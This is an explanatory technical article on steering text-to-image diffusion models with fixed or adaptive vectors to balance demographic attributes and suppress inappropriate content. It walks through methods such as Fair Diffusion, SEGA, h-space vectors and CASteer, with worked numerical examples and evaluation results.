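# Fixed steering directions in text-to-image diffusion models, and why they weaken on complex prompts

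## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image, and where a vector can be added

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models, and the newer FLUX both work this way. Steering means changing what such a model draws without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. A researcher takes a direction, or vector, which is a list of numbers that stands for an attribute such as "female" or "wearing glasses", and adds it to the numbers the model computes while making the image. The simplest version uses the same vector for every prompt. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, argued that such fixed vectors cannot adjust to the input and become less effective on complex prompts, but in experiments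 from 2026 fixed vectors did work on some demanding prompts. "Adding a vector" can mean several different operations, so judging the dispute requires some idea of what happens inside the model.

### Denoising and guidance

In training, developers add random noise to clean images and the network learns to estimate that noise. Generation runs the other way. The model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts a small part, and takes the result as the input for the next step. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, the paper that introduced the steering method Fair Diffusion, write one step in simplified form as

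z_next = z − ε(z, c)

Here z is the image in progress, c is a numerical encoding of the prompt, and ε is the noise prediction. In practice, samplers use the noise prediction to estimate the finished image, then move to a slightly less noisy state consistent with that estimate. A few dozen steps are usually enough, with the early steps setting the layout and the late ones refining detail. Many models run these steps on a compressed version of the image, such as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which a separate decoder then expands into pixels.

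The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes. With the prompt "A photo of a doctor", some starting noises produce a man and the rest produce a woman. Steering is meant to change the proportion of each.

Samplers also exaggerate the influence of the prompt, through a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they randomly drop the description, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At each step the sampler then computes

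ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

where s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w)ε(z, c) − wε(z), with s = 1 + w.) Suppose a noise prediction had only two numbers, (0.2, 0.5) without the prompt and (0.4, 0.4) with it. The difference is (0.2, −0.1). At s = 7.5, a common setting, the sampler multiplies that difference to (1.5, −0.75) and arrives at (1.7, −0.25). At s = 1 it would simply use the prediction with the prompt, and at s = 0 it would ignore the prompt altogether. Stronger guidance improves individual images at the cost of variety.

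The network that makes these predictions comes in two main designs. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and SDXL use a U-Net, which shrinks the image in progress through successively smaller layers to a narrow middle and then expands it again, while skip connections carry information past the middle. SD3.5 and FLUX use a transformer, which represents image patches and pieces of the prompt as vectors called tokens and passes them through a stack of similar blocks with no narrow middle. The transformers predict a velocity, roughly the direction from the clean image to the noise, while the U-Net models predict the noise itself. The guidance formula is the same with velocities in place of noise predictions, but the widely used FLUX.1-dev has guidance built in and needs only one pass per step.

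### Where a vector can enter

The intermediate values that a network computes for a particular input are its activations. A steering vector v has the same length as some activation h, and steering replaces h with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the attribute. In a survey of steering in language models, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the general recipe: pick a concept, compute its direction in activation space, add that direction while the model runs. The recipe rests on the idea that networks represent many concepts as approximately straight directions. Researchers had earlier found such directions in word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, and in older image generators, where moving along one line changed a facial expression and left the network itself untouched. Ostermann and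 colleagues hold that the idea need not be true of every concept or every layer for steering to work.

A steering vector can be added to several activations in a diffusion model. The first is the text embedding, which encodes the prompt before denoising starts. *SHIFT* (2026) adds a vector to the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. A change at this stage can affect the image only through the text information that the image network takes as input.

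A U-Net reads the prompt in its cross-attention layers, whose output at each image position is the information that position draws from the prompt's words. *CASteer* (2025) builds a separate vector for each of these layers and each denoising step. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) reuse the mechanism for gender and other demographic attributes, adding the same vector at every image position. Cross-attention may not be the best place to add a vector when the prompt doesn't specify the attribute. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images of people from prompts that left gender open and trained simple classifiers to predict the gender in the final image from each layer. The classifiers did better on self-attention layers, where image positions draw on one another, than on cross-attention layers. This is plausible because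 the prompts contain no information about gender.

The activations in the narrow middle of the U-Net, its bottleneck, are called h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an example in which adding a difference vector there makes a face smile. But Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, points out that skip connections let information bypass the bottleneck, so no single layer determines the whole image. She moved activations from one image's generation into another's, layer by layer. The most influential layers were in the bottleneck and just after it in SDXL, but before it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so a good place to add a vector in one model may be a poor one in another.

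A direction can also be added to the network's output, the noise prediction. Fair Diffusion and FairGen both do this. No layer in the current step processes the addition, so it affects the network only through the slightly altered image that the next step takes as input.

Transformers have no bottleneck to steer, so the vector is added to their token streams instead. In SD3.5 Medium, image tokens and text tokens run in two parallel streams, and in each block every token can draw on both. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) adds the same vector to every token in a stream after each block, with different vectors for the two streams and for the early and late steps. *SHIFT* also steers text tokens, but the vector it adds may differ from token to token.

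With guidance, the effect of α depends on where the vector is added. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and a vector can be added to either pass or both. The guidance formula multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by s and a change in the unprompted prediction by 1 − s, so at s = 7.5 the multipliers are 7.5 and −6.5. An equal change in both predictions therefore keeps its original size, while the same change in the prompted prediction alone becomes 7.5 times as large. This is why Meral and colleagues use separate vectors for the two passes, and why steering strengths from different papers are rarely comparable.

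### What an intervention keeps constant

When researchers call a method "fixed" or "static", they may mean any of five things.

| Choice | Constant version | Version that depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One stored vector for "female" | A direction computed afresh from each prompt |
| Strength | One value of α for all prompts | A larger α where the default skew is stronger |
| Place | The same layers and image positions every time | Only the part of the image that shows the relevant person |
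| Timing | The same denoising steps every time | Steps chosen by how far the image has settled |
| Decision to intervene | Steering always on | A gate that leaves some prompts alone |

A fixed steering vector is the same for every prompt, but it may differ between layers and between steps. Fair Diffusion instead fixes an edit text, such as "female person", and the shift this text causes changes as the image develops. Most methods keep some choices fixed and vary others. For example, Zaleska and colleagues use the same direction and layers for all images but pick a separate strength for each debiasing task.

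If a method that keeps all five fixed fails on a difficult prompt, the failure alone does not show which one caused it. The direction may have been wrong for that prompt, or right but too weak.

### Four kinds of prompt complexity

"Complex prompt" is just as loose a term. Length is one part of complexity, but a prompt can get longer without adding a story or surroundings, as when "a photo of a nurse" becomes "a sharp, evenly lit colour photograph, printed on matt paper, of a nurse".

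Prompts also differ in how much scene detail they include. Kang and colleagues compared short templates, such as "photo portrait of a nurse", with scenario prompts, which describe a person doing something in a setting, such as "A computer programmer works hard in office". The details of a scene can carry associations of their own. Li, Chang and Chen give the example "an assistant wearing a pink hat" in *How Bias Binds* (2026). In the text encoder they examined, "pink" lies close to images of women, while "hat" correlates with images of men. In their measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding worn or carried objects to the prompt strengthened the gender skew for assistants and secretaries but weakened it for mechanics and nurses.

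A prompt may also state the attribute outright. Gaintseva and colleagues call "a photo of a doctor" attribute-neutral and "a photo of a male doctor" attribute-specific. A method that balances gender for the first prompt should leave the second as it is, but a vector strong enough to balance the first may override the word "male" in the second.

Finally, a prompt can describe several people, as in "a doctor talks with a nurse in a corridor". A single vector added at every image position pushes both people the same way, even if the user wants to change only one.

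### Demographic skew as the test case

In principle, these methods could be tested on any attribute. The prompt "a photo of flowers" does not specify a colour, so the random noise and patterns in the model's training data determine it, just as they determine the gender of a doctor. Demographic attributes became the usual test partly because the results matter to people and partly because these attributes are easy to measure. An ordinary job title leaves gender open, the unsteered model has a strong default, and an automatic classifier can label thousands of faces.

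Stable Diffusion still defaults strongly to men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of the model, and their classifier labelled 76.4% of the images male. Even for historically majority-female occupations, the figure was 57.6%. Women make up 48% of scientists in US workforce data but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the model. The male share was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for SD 3 Medium. This comparison between generations is weaker evidence than the overall skew because Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width and height SDXL and SD 3 were designed for.

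Commercial systems differ in which gender they draw more often. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the January 2026 versions of two systems with four neutral phrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, and the classifier labelled more than 96% of all the faces white. Wording had a large effect on GPT Image 1.5, which drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone". With 400 images per phrase and system, that gap is too large to be chance. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports familiar occupational stereotypes in other recent image generators, with mostly male doctors and athletes and mostly female nurses and models, though from only ten images per occupation and generator.

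Users could of course ask for what they want in the prompt, but rewording is a blunt tool. In the tests of *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), prompts meant to counter the skew often flipped Grok-2 Image to all-female chief executives and software engineers, while FLUX.1-dev changed much less. Steering promises finer control, and the parity gap measures how much of it a method delivers. It is the absolute difference between the share of images that show an attribute and the target share:

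parity gap = |observed share − target share|

Gaintseva and colleagues set the target share for each value of an attribute at 1/n, where n is the number of values. For gender the target is 0.5, because current classifiers sort faces by appearance into two categories, a limitation that Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Equal shares are a choice, and the same formula works with other targets, such as a 70/30 split or shares taken from workforce statistics. Gaintseva and colleagues found that unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew women in 3.0% of its images of chief executives, a gap of 0.47 from the target, and men in 0.7% of its images of nurses, a gap of 0.493. The average gap over eight occupations was 0.403.

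The gap has to be measured for each prompt before averaging. If a researcher pools the images first, the missing female executives and missing male nurses cancel out, and a heavily skewed model looks fair. Even a perfectly balanced model will show an average gap by chance, of about 0.04 with 100 images per prompt and about 0.013 with 1,000.

Some papers report a related quantity, Fairness Discrepancy, the distance between the whole observed distribution and the target distribution. As Zaleska and colleagues define it, it cannot exceed 0.71 for a two-valued attribute with equal targets. Li and colleagues report values up to 0.98 under the same name, so they must be using a different scale, and the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

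The unsteered gap varies with the kind of prompt. For SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues measured 0.381 on the plain template, 0.333 on long prompts with more context and 0.262 on prompts with several subjects. A small gap after steering on a complex prompt may therefore partly reflect a smaller gap before steering, so a fair comparison uses the same model, unsteered, on the same prompts.

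## How Fair Diffusion adds a fixed instruction to the noise prediction

Fair Diffusion changes only the network's output, the noise prediction. Friedrich and colleagues designed it for a user who wants women in about half the pictures without changing a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter".

The user first fills in a lookup table, which lists concepts that the model draws in a skewed way and the edit texts to apply to each. When a prompt contains a listed concept, the system flips a coin. On heads it steers towards "female person" and away from "male person", and on tails it does the reverse. The text encoder converts the edit texts into numbers just as it converts the prompt, and the sampler adds an extra term, γ (gamma), to the guided noise prediction:

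ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z)) + γ(z, c_e)

Everything before γ is ordinary classifier-free guidance with the prompt encoding c. The encodings of the edit texts, c_e, enter only through γ.

The method leaves a prompt unsteered only when the prompt matches no entry in the lookup table. This check is crude because an entry for "firefighter" could also match a prompt that already specifies gender, such as "a male firefighter". In their experiments, Friedrich and colleagues steered every image, whether or not the unsteered model was skewed for that occupation. They hoped that a later version would detect skew automatically.

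The coin flip controls the proportions over many images, while each single image gets a full push in one direction. Suppose that the unsteered model draws women in a share p of its images, that the coin picks "female" with probability r, and that the edit succeeds in determining the gender in a share q of images, equally often in both directions. The share of women after steering is then

(1 − q) · p + q · r

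and the distance from the target r shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. Take the chief executives that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew as women only 3% of the time. If the edit works in 90% of images, a fair coin brings the share to 45.3%. If it works in 10%, the share reaches only 7.7%. A fair coin cannot make up for a weak edit, so the parity gap that remains after steering is mostly a measure of how often the individual edits fail.

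### SEGA, the algorithm that computes the shift

The term γ comes from semantic guidance (SEGA), an image-editing algorithm that Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) introduced. Fair Diffusion could use a different editing algorithm instead.

For each edit text, the network makes one more noise prediction at the current step. SEGA subtracts from it the prediction made without any text:

ψ = ε(z, c_e) − ε(z)

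To steer away from a concept, Fair Diffusion reverses the sign. The subtraction is the same as in classifier-free guidance, with the edit text in place of the prompt. If the network's predictions were exact, adding ψ would move the image in the direction that most quickly raises the probability of "female person" as a description of it. That direction depends on the current image. Brack and colleagues point out that real predictions don't guarantee this, so they rely on experiments to show that the edits work.

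In Stable Diffusion 1.5, ψ contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image. They roughly follow a bell curve, and Brack and colleagues found that the most extreme 1% to 5% are enough to produce the desired change. SEGA therefore ranks the numbers by absolute size, sets all but the largest to zero and multiplies the rest by an edit scale. A threshold of 0.95 keeps about 820 numbers for each edit text. Brack and colleagues mapped the numbers kept for "glasses" and found them clustered around where the glasses appeared. The rest of the picture stays largely as it was, and several edits can run at once with little interference.

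Two further devices control the timing. During a warm-up period SEGA computes the shift without applying it, which preserves the layout of the picture. SEGA also keeps a running average of past shifts, ν (nu), and adds a fraction of it to the current one, which speeds up changes that keep pointing the same way:

γ = (thresholded and scaled ψ, summed over the edit texts) + s_m · ν

new ν = β · ν + (1 − β) · γ

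The average already builds up during the warm-up, so the first shift that SEGA applies has some momentum behind it.

The values below come from example code for editing one firefighter image at a guidance scale of 7, published in *Repository to the Paper Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023). The last column summarises the advice of Brack and colleagues.

| Setting | What it controls | Example | Advice |
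|---|---|---|---|
| Edit scale | Size of the shift | 4 | 3 to 4 for delicate changes; often above 20 without loss of quality |
| Threshold | Share of entries set to zero | 0.95 | 0.95 or more for most edits; 0.8 to 0.9 for a change of style |
| Warm-up | Steps before the edit begins | 10 | 15 or more to change details only |
| Momentum scale, s_m | Share of the running average added | 0.3 | Optional |
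| Momentum decay, β | How slowly the average changes | 0.6 | Higher for steadier momentum |

Fair Diffusion needs no training, and the user can change the edit texts for each image without changing the network's weights. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, therefore class it as guidance applied after training, in contrast to fine-tuning, and *Debias Anything* (2026) lists it among the methods that need no retraining. It slows generation, however, because ordinary guidance needs two noise predictions per step and a pair of edit texts raises that to four. According to *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024), it needs two to three times as many network evaluations.

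### One step in numbers

Suppose the noise prediction had only four entries, and the threshold kept only the largest entry for each edit text. The prompt is "A photo of the face of a firefighter", the coin flip came out "female", and the other settings match the example code.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without text | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
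| Prediction with the prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Guided prediction (s = 7) | 1.60 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Prediction with "female person" | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Prediction with "male person" | 0.23 | 0.49 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| ψ towards "female person" | 0.02 | −0.02 | **0.15** | 0.01 |
| ψ away from "male person" | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **−0.12** |
| Kept entries × 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.48 |
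| γ, with momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| Final prediction | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0.65 | −1.00 |

The momentum row uses an assumed running average of (0, 0, 0.50, −0.40) from earlier steps. SEGA adds three tenths of this average, then updates the average to (0, 0, 0.60, −0.48). Entries 1 and 2, where the prompt has a strong effect and gender has almost none, keep their guided values. If the coin had come up the other way, every ψ would have changed sign and the kept entries would have contributed (0, 0, −0.60, 0.48), the opposite shift.

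The sampler then removes a little noise, which gives a new z, and the network makes all four predictions again.

### What is static about it

The prompt encoding c does not appear in γ. Fair Diffusion uses the same edit texts, edit scale and other settings for "a firefighter" as for a paragraph about a firefighter at a family dinner.

Friedrich and colleagues present this independence as an advantage. A program that changes the gender by rewriting the prompt has to find the right place for the new word, which is hard when the prompt only implies a gender. An instruction applied alongside the prompt avoids this problem. Friedrich's team compared SEGA with two rewritten prompts on a few firefighter images. The prompt "A photo of the face of a female firefighter" changed helmets, clothes and backgrounds, and in some images still failed to change the apparent gender. A longer prompt, which added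 that anyone can be a firefighter irrespective of gender, produced entirely different pictures. SEGA changed the gender and kept the composition.

The instruction is constant, but the vector it produces changes during sampling because the sampler recomputes γ at every step from the image in progress. The prompt can therefore influence γ indirectly, by shaping that image. At the first step z is pure noise, so two prompts that start from the same noise get the same ψ. Their shifts diverge as the two images develop, because the direction of the shift and the set of entries that pass the threshold both depend on the image. The edit scale and the warm-up stay fixed, and the decision to steer was also fixed in the original experiments.

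Calling Fair Diffusion "a static vector" is therefore imprecise, because it holds an instruction constant rather than a vector. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) similarly separates methods that intervene during denoising from those that transform embeddings in a fixed way or use control directions that "remain unchanged throughout sampling", and by that test Fair Diffusion is not static.

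Its ability to adapt is still limited, because γ depends on how the image looks and not directly on what the prompt specifies. If the prompt pulls towards men, classifier-free guidance multiplies that pull by 7 while the edit scale stays at 4. In the worked step, the prompt had no effect on entry 3, so the edit shifted that entry by the full 0.75. Had the prompt lowered the entry by 0.15, guidance would have contributed −1.05 and outweighed the edit. A larger edit scale would fix this case, but the user would have to know in advance that the prompt needed one.

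By 2025 some of Fair Diffusion's inventors had come to see its independence from the prompt as a problem. Friedrich and colleagues wrote that a simplified version, which steers at random regardless of the prompt, "lacks prompt awareness". It varies gender in images of chief executives, which may be useful, but also in images of popes.

### A truly frozen vector

Brack and colleagues also tested a constant shift. They computed the guidance for "glasses" while generating one image, then added it unchanged when generating images from other prompts, without making a new prediction for "glasses". In their main examples, every face wore glasses, even when the style changed from a photograph to a drawing. In the appendix, the frozen guidance added glasses to three images and failed on three others without visibly damaging them.

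According to Brack and colleagues, the transfer works only between images that start from the same noise and have a similar composition. Going from a human face to an animal or an object requires computing the guidance again, and they report that SEGA can easily add glasses to the three failed images once it does this.

A likely reason is that each entry in the noise prediction corresponds to a position in the picture. The entries that remain for "glasses" are where the eyes are, so a stored shift contains a position as well as an attribute. With the same starting noise and a similar prompt, the next face tends to appear in the same place. With different noise, the eyes may be elsewhere, and the stored shift is then applied to a cheek or a wall.

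This small demonstration covered only one attribute, glasses, which occupy a more definite place in an image than gender does. It gives good reason to recompute a shift that acts on the noise prediction. It is much weaker evidence against constant vectors inside the network, because researchers often add those equally at every image position, and a vector added this way stores no location that could be wrong.

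### Statistical parity as the target

The target that Friedrich and colleagues chose is statistical parity, which they define as

P(y = 1 | a = 1) = P(y = 1 | a = 0)

Here y = 1 means that an image carries a given label, such as "firefighter", and a is the protected attribute, gender, coded as 0 or 1. The equation requires the label to be equally likely for both genders, which means only that women must make up the same share of the firefighters as of all the images. A target of 50% therefore also assumes that the whole collection should be balanced. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) explicitly state this assumption in the journal version of the paper, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*.

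For gender, Fair Diffusion accepts any share between 46% and 54%. It justifies the margin on the grounds that gender is continuous and births do not split exactly in half. Sampling error is a more practical reason. With 250 images per occupation, even a method that picked gender by a fair coin flip would miss this range by chance for about 18% of occupations, or roughly 28 out of 150.

The definition works only for attributes that a researcher can name, measure and separate from one another. Friedrich and colleagues consider it one choice among many and hold that no universal definition of fairness exists. They also consider it legitimate to over-represent a group temporarily to draw attention to discrimination, or to shift proportions gradually so that a society gets used to them. A user only has to change the coin's probability to aim for a different split, and a malicious user could use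 the same control to make the skew worse.

### The original evaluation

Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then generated all 37,500 again from the same starting noise with Fair Diffusion switched on. Every prompt used the template "A photo of the face of a ...", and they labelled each face's gender with FairFace, an automatic classifier.

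The Fair Diffusion paper divided the occupations by the share of women in matching images from LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection where Stable Diffusion's training images came from, so that opposite skews would not cancel out. Women were the majority for 64 occupations and men for 86. The unsteered model's average over all 150 occupations already fell inside the fair band, but the medians of both groups lay clearly outside it, further out than in LAION-5B itself. The model exaggerated LAION-5B's skew for 56% of occupations, reproduced it to within four points for 22% and reduced it for another 22%.

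Fair Diffusion moved both group medians into the band, along with all six occupations that Friedrich and colleagues show individually (firefighter, coach, designer, teacher, social worker and aide). This is good evidence that the method works on plain portraits, but a group's median can be inside the band even when many of its occupations are outside it. Friedrich and colleagues report some remaining variation. Chance explains part of it, though later tests also found that results varied between occupations.

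A user study by Brack and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Starting from "an image of the face of a random person", they used SEGA to change ten attributes one at a time. For gender, they edited 241 images. The raters agreed on 99% of them, and the edit succeeded in all of those. If q is that close to 1, a fair coin should produce nearly equal shares. But even on these simple portraits, one set of strengths did not suit every edit, and the success rate for baldness was only 82%. Removing long hair takes a larger change because it fills much of a portrait, and Brack and colleagues concluded that their settings had been too weak for it.

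They turned to human raters because an automatic classifier that was over 95% accurate on real photographs was less than 20% accurate on generated images for some attributes. The occupation results relied on FairFace, a different classifier, so this does not directly undermine them. But Friedrich and colleagues also found that FairFace's labels were uncertain when an edit left a person's gender unclear.

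The wording of the instruction mattered too. Friedrich and colleagues tried four alternatives to the pair "female person" and "male person", and all four reduced the skew, but none brought both groups into the band. Steering towards "female person" without steering away from "male person" worked less well than doing both. Steering away from "male person, female person" while steering towards "female person" also did worse, since the two instructions partly cancel. Edit texts built on "gender" or "non-binary person" did worse because the model represents those terms poorly. Friedrich and colleagues kept the settings low in all these tests to preserve the original pictures, so stronger steering might have helped but would have changed the pictures more.

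The clearest outlier was "dishwasher". When prompted for the face of a dishwasher, Stable Diffusion mostly generated the fronts of kitchen appliances, so the instruction "female person" had few people to change. A search of LAION-5B for the same phrase also returned mainly machines. Friedrich and colleagues attributed the problem to the ambiguous phrase and recommended testing other prompts.

The journal version keeps the template but greatly enlarges the experiment, adding three models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, and Paella, which builds images from a fixed vocabulary of small pieces. Friedrich and colleagues report that the method reduced gender skew in all of them. They also tested age in three bands: 0 to 19, 20 to 39, and 40 and over. For each image, they steered towards one randomly chosen band and away from the other two. Unsteered Stable Diffusion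 1.5 drew mostly people between 20 and 39, while Fair Diffusion brought each band's share to within four percentage points of one third.

Fair Diffusion generated 487,500 images, all from one sentence in which only the occupation changed. The other prompts it shows, such as "A photo of a happy couple", are just as short and serve only as illustrations. None of its measurements covers long prompts or prompts that describe a person doing something in a setting.

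Brack and colleagues also tested SEGA on a different task with more varied prompts. They used a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate images, and steered away from a fixed list of unwanted concepts. The share of inappropriate images fell from 38% to 11% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 38% to 15% in DeepFloyd IF, so a fixed instruction can have a large effect across many prompts. Suppressing content is easier than reaching parity, however, because any push away from the unwanted content helps, whereas parity requires the edit to succeed almost every time. For chief executives, who start at 3% women, the edit would have to work in about 91% of images just to reach the edge of the fair band. Kang and colleagues later tested Fair Diffusion on scenario prompts and found that its effect on gender almost disappeared in one model.

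## Constant vectors added inside the network

Fair Diffusion recomputes its shift at every denoising step. Other methods compute a vector once, store it, and add it to the network's activations whatever the prompt. To balance gender, most of them keep Fair Diffusion's coin flip and add the stored vector for the gender it selects. They differ mainly in how researchers find the vector. Several keep the vector's direction fixed but vary its strength with the input.

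### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, were the first to show that shifting a diffusion model's bottleneck activations (h-space) can make meaningful edits to images. Their models took no prompt, and each generated only one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches. To make a face smile, they searched for a shift in h-space that moved the picture from "face" towards "smiling face" according to CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They report that the same shift has the same effect on different images, that scaling the shift scales the change, that shifts for several attributes can be combined, and that roughly the same shift works at every step. If these properties held for every model and prompt, one stored vector per attribute would be enough.

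The most direct evidence is a transfer test in which Kwon and colleagues fitted a "smiling" shift to one face and added it to other faces, which then smiled too. When they fitted a shift to the noise prediction instead, it distorted the other faces. Brack and colleagues similarly found that frozen "glasses" guidance transfers only between images with a similar composition. However, the photographs in Kwon's test are all cropped and aligned alike, so the mouth is always in about the same place. The test doesn't show that a stored shift works when a person may stand anywhere in the picture.

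Most of the other edits in the paper do not use a constant vector. Fitting a shift for many steps was slow, so Kwon and colleagues trained a small network that takes the bottleneck activations as input and outputs a shift for each image and step. In a study, 80 participants compared its face edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model. They preferred the small network's edits 95% of the time for attributes that occur in the training photographs and 63% of the time for unfamiliar ones, such as the style of a Pixar film. These results are evidence for steering that adapts to the input, not for constant vectors.

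Kwon and colleagues also changed the sampler. They calculated that a shift largely cancels out if it affects both the estimate of the finished image and the move to a less noisy state, so they applied it only to the estimate. This requires a second pass through the network. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports very similar edits without the second pass, after simple rescaling.

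Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, brought constant h-space vectors to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method finds a vector for "female" without labelled photographs or CLIP:

1. Generate 1,000 images from a prompt that states the attribute, "a photo of a woman".
2. Add known random noise ε to one of these images, which gives a noisy image x.
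3. Let the frozen model predict the noise from x with a prompt that omits the attribute, "a photo of a person", while adding a vector v to the bottleneck.
4. Adjust v to make the prediction more accurate, and repeat for 10,000 steps.

In symbols, the method looks for

v* = argmin over v of Σ ‖ε − ε(x, c⁻, v)‖²

where c⁻ encodes the prompt without the attribute and the sum runs over images and noise levels. The images all show women, but the prompt doesn't mention gender, so the model can reduce its error by using v to supply the missing information. The result is a fitted vector, because it comes from optimising the model's output. During generation, the sampler replaces h with h + v at every step, with no adjustable strength.

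This "vector" has 1,280 numbers for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid, or 81,920 in total, so it can change the middle of the picture differently from the edges even though it is the same for every prompt.

Li, Shen and colleagues tested it on the 36 occupations of WinoBias, a benchmark of jobs with gender stereotypes, and generated 150 images for each. They measured skew with the deviation ratio:

Δ = max over groups of |observed share − 1/n| / (1 − 1/n)

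where n is the number of groups. For gender, this is twice the parity gap. The average fell from 0.68 to 0.17 for gender and from 0.56 to 0.23 for race, which they divided into black, white and Asian. With 150 images per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.07 for gender by chance.

Vectors learned only from "person" carried over to many jobs, but unevenly. The gender deviation fell from 0.92 to 0.00 for doctors and from 1.00 to 0.14 for mechanics, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers and from 1.00 to 0.62 for nurses. Since the unsteered nurses all had the same gender, the vector for the other gender must have worked in only about 38% of the images that received it. Hairdressers, housekeepers and receptionists also remained heavily skewed. The "male" vector may have been too weak for stereotypically female jobs, or it may have pointed in the wrong direction.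 Li, Shen and colleagues did not vary its strength in this test, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also learned safety vectors and tested them on prompts that tend to produce sexual images. Adding a vector fitted to "anti-sexual" images cut the share of inappropriate results from 37% to 22%, while subtracting a vector fitted to "sexual" images cut it only to 30%. Reversing a vector's sign is therefore not always as effective as learning the opposite concept.

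### Mean differences in cross-attention

Researchers can also compute a vector without any optimisation. In *CASteer*, the user writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach", and generates both images from the same starting noise. For every cross-attention layer l and denoising step t, the method averages the outputs over all image positions and all pairs, then subtracts:

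s(l, t) = average with the concept − average without it

It then rescales this mean-difference vector to a standard length. Unlike the h-space vectors above, s(l, t) is averaged over positions, so it contains no information about where a feature belongs.

The pairs need variety, because anything that regularly accompanies the concept ends up in the vector. *CASteer* uses 50 pairs for concrete concepts such as the cartoon dog Snoopy. For abstract concepts that involve people, it combines 15 subjects with 14 additions, such as "smiling" and "playing guitar", into 210 pairs. Choosing the pairs takes judgement and can introduce the user's biases.

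During generation, the basic update is

new output = old output + α · s(l, t)

Gaintseva and colleagues use the same formula in *EquiSteer*.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and a researcher built a vector for "female" from three pairs of prompts:

| Prompt | Without "female" | With "female" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | (1.0, 2.0) | (2.5, 2.6) | (1.5, 0.6) |
| "a teacher" | (3.0, 1.0) | (3.9, 1.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |
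| "a pilot" | (0.5, 3.0) | (1.7, 4.2) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| Average | (1.5, 2.0) | (2.7, 2.9) | (1.2, 0.9) |

The average difference has length √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5, and dividing by that length gives s = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the user asks for "a firefighter" and sets α to 1.5. An image position with activation (2.0, 1.0) moves to (3.2, 1.9), and one with activation (0.4, 1.6) moves to (1.6, 2.5). Both move by (1.2, 0.9), which is not exactly right for any of the three original prompts. They would move by the same amount for "a firefighter at a family dinner".

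For its main results, *CASteer* adjusts the steering strength for each activation instead of using a constant α. The paper points out that "an angry man" and "a furious man" express different amounts of anger, so removing it completely takes different strengths. The method measures how much of the concept an activation already contains by taking its dot product with s. For the activation (2.0, 1.0), this is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 2.2. The method then subtracts s multiplied by twice this amount. A variant leaves the activation unchanged if the dot product is negative.

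With this adjustable strength, steering Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the number of exposed body parts found by an automatic detector from 646 to 7 on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The count was 12 when the method also changed activations with a negative dot product. Image quality did not suffer. A broader vector, averaged over seven kinds of inappropriate content, had a weaker effect, reducing the share of inappropriate images from 49% to 26%. One direction per layer and step can therefore work for thousands of prompts, provided that the strength adapts.

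### Classifier weights as directions

A classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations also provides a steering direction. Zaleska and colleagues made steering vectors from the classifiers they had used to compare self-attention and cross-attention. Each classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation number by a weight and adds up the results to predict the label. They had fitted it to one layer's activations, averaged over all positions in the image, for images from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". The steering vector is the list of weights, rescaled to length 1.

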